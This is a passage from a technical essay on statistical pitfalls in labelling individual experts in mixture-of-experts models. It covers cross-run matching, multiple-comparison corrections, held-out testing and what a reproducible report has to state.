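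They also compared the 20 words that each expert promoted most. The best matches had an average overlap of 0.13 to 0.15 (shared words divided by all the words on either list), or about five shared words. The paper describes this as roughly 500 times the chance level of 0.0003.

That chance level applies to one random pair, whereas the measured overlap is the best of 1,024 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 32,000, two random lists of 20 words share 0.0125 words on average. About 13 of 1,024 random lists would therefore share a word with a given list, so the best match would nearly always share at least one. One shared word gives an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026. The measured overlap is about five times this corrected chance level, which is still evidence that some roles return, but only in part.

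The paper also cites Tran and colleagues, who found that separately trained MoE models with the same architecture lie in the same low-loss region once their components are put in a matching order. This suggests that much of the difference between training runs may come from how the components are ordered, though it doesn't show that any particular expert role recurs across runs.

To match experts by function, a researcher can run both models on the same texts and record where each expert runs or how high its logit is. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity between these records. Suppose expert A1 in one model has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and B2 in the other, while A2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing the closest experts first gives A1–B1 and A2–B2, with a total of 1.0, but the algorithm chooses A1–B2 and A2–B1, with a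 total of 1.6.

*PRISM* (2026) used this algorithm on a vision model that learns from several other vision models, its teachers. After matching, the pattern of which experts served which teacher was the same across seeds, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The result may not carry over to language models, which have no such teachers.

Matching also creates some apparent similarity by itself, because the algorithm selects the most similar pairing. Researchers should therefore match experts on one set of texts and measure their similarity on another. Even then, forcing experts into pairs hides cases where one expert's role is split between two experts or has moved to a different layer.

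### Searching ten thousand experts

A model with 40 layers and 256 experts per layer has 10,240 experts to test, and about 512 of them would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. With 30 texts in each group, about 30 of those would also have a Cohen's d above 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The table shows how high d can get by chance. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the experts are independent.

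| Texts per group | d that one expert in 10,240 would exceed by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

Expert 114's d of 3.88 would be far beyond the reach of chance with 30 texts in each group, but not with five.

With 10,240 candidate experts, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.000005, so an expert needs a d of about 1.3 to pass with 30 texts per group. Ternovtsii and Bilak use Holm's slightly less strict version, which relaxes the threshold a little after each test that passes. This relaxation makes almost no difference when only a few of the 10,240 experts pass.

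Experts' scores are not independent, because they are computed from the same states. A permutation test allows for this. The researcher shuffles the texts between the two groups, repeats the whole search and records the highest d. Doing this 1,000 times shows how high the top expert's d tends to be when group membership means nothing. If the texts come in matched pairs, the researcher instead randomly swaps the labels within each pair.

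Correcting for multiple comparisons controls false discoveries, but the top-scoring expert's measured effect is still inflated. Suppose an expert has a true d of 0.5. To rank first in a search with 30 texts per group, it would usually have to score above 1.1. Its measured effect would then be more than twice its true effect, and the effect would seem to shrink in a careful replication.

The remedy is to choose the expert on one set of texts and measure it on another, as Lu and colleagues did with their 128 test facts. The second test covers only one expert, so a d of about 0.52 is enough for significance with 30 new texts per group. An expert with a true d of 0.5 would still fail that test about half the time, so a single failure is weak evidence against a modest effect.

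The two sets must not share texts, because tokens from one text resemble each other. Sakthivel and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single tokens when calculating their margins of error. Prompts written from one template also share quirks, so a random split of such prompts is a weak test.

Felicio's study shows why testing on new kinds of text matters. Felicio found a formula that uses a standard measure of divergence to estimate how many of a model's top predictions change under compression. On the original texts, different compression methods fitted the formula to within about 5.5%. Before generating a new collection of program code, Felicio recorded a prediction that every method would fit as closely on it. The prediction failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43%. It was stricter than the original finding, and most of the original data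 would also have failed it, but the largest deviations were far outside the earlier range.

Held-out texts cannot correct a flaw they share with the original texts. If self-examination texts are always longer than their controls, an expert that responds to length will pass every test. Comparing the chosen expert with others helps reveal such flaws. Herbst and colleagues compare each expert's specialisation score with that of a simulated expert that receives random tokens, because a small sample of tokens can look specialised by chance. Real experts from the same layer with a similar load provide a stricter comparison. If many of them also separate self-examination texts from controls, the difference between the texts is probably too broad to support a label for one expert.

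### What a report has to state

Another researcher can repeat a finding about a single expert only if the report gives the following details:

- the exact version of the weights, the precision of the experts and the router, and whether anyone retrained the router after compression
- the inference engine and its version, the type of GPU, the batch size, and whether the software ran in batch-invariant mode
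- the capture point, including whether it comes before or after the normalisation gain, and whether the log holds logits, gate weights or selections
- the texts, including the chat template and any generated answers, and which of their tokens count
- the number of experts searched, including those in layers or experiments that the researcher later dropped, and the rule for choosing the winner
- the result on texts that played no part in the choice, with the number of texts in each group
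- the same measurement for random experts from the same layer with a similar load

Sakthivel and colleagues come close to this standard on the technical side. They record the versions of their code, model and software packages, and publish the selected experts for every token, so anyone can recalculate their routing statistics without a GPU. For a claim about one expert, the log should also include that expert's logit and the logit at the cutoff, which would show how many of the expert's selections were near-ties.
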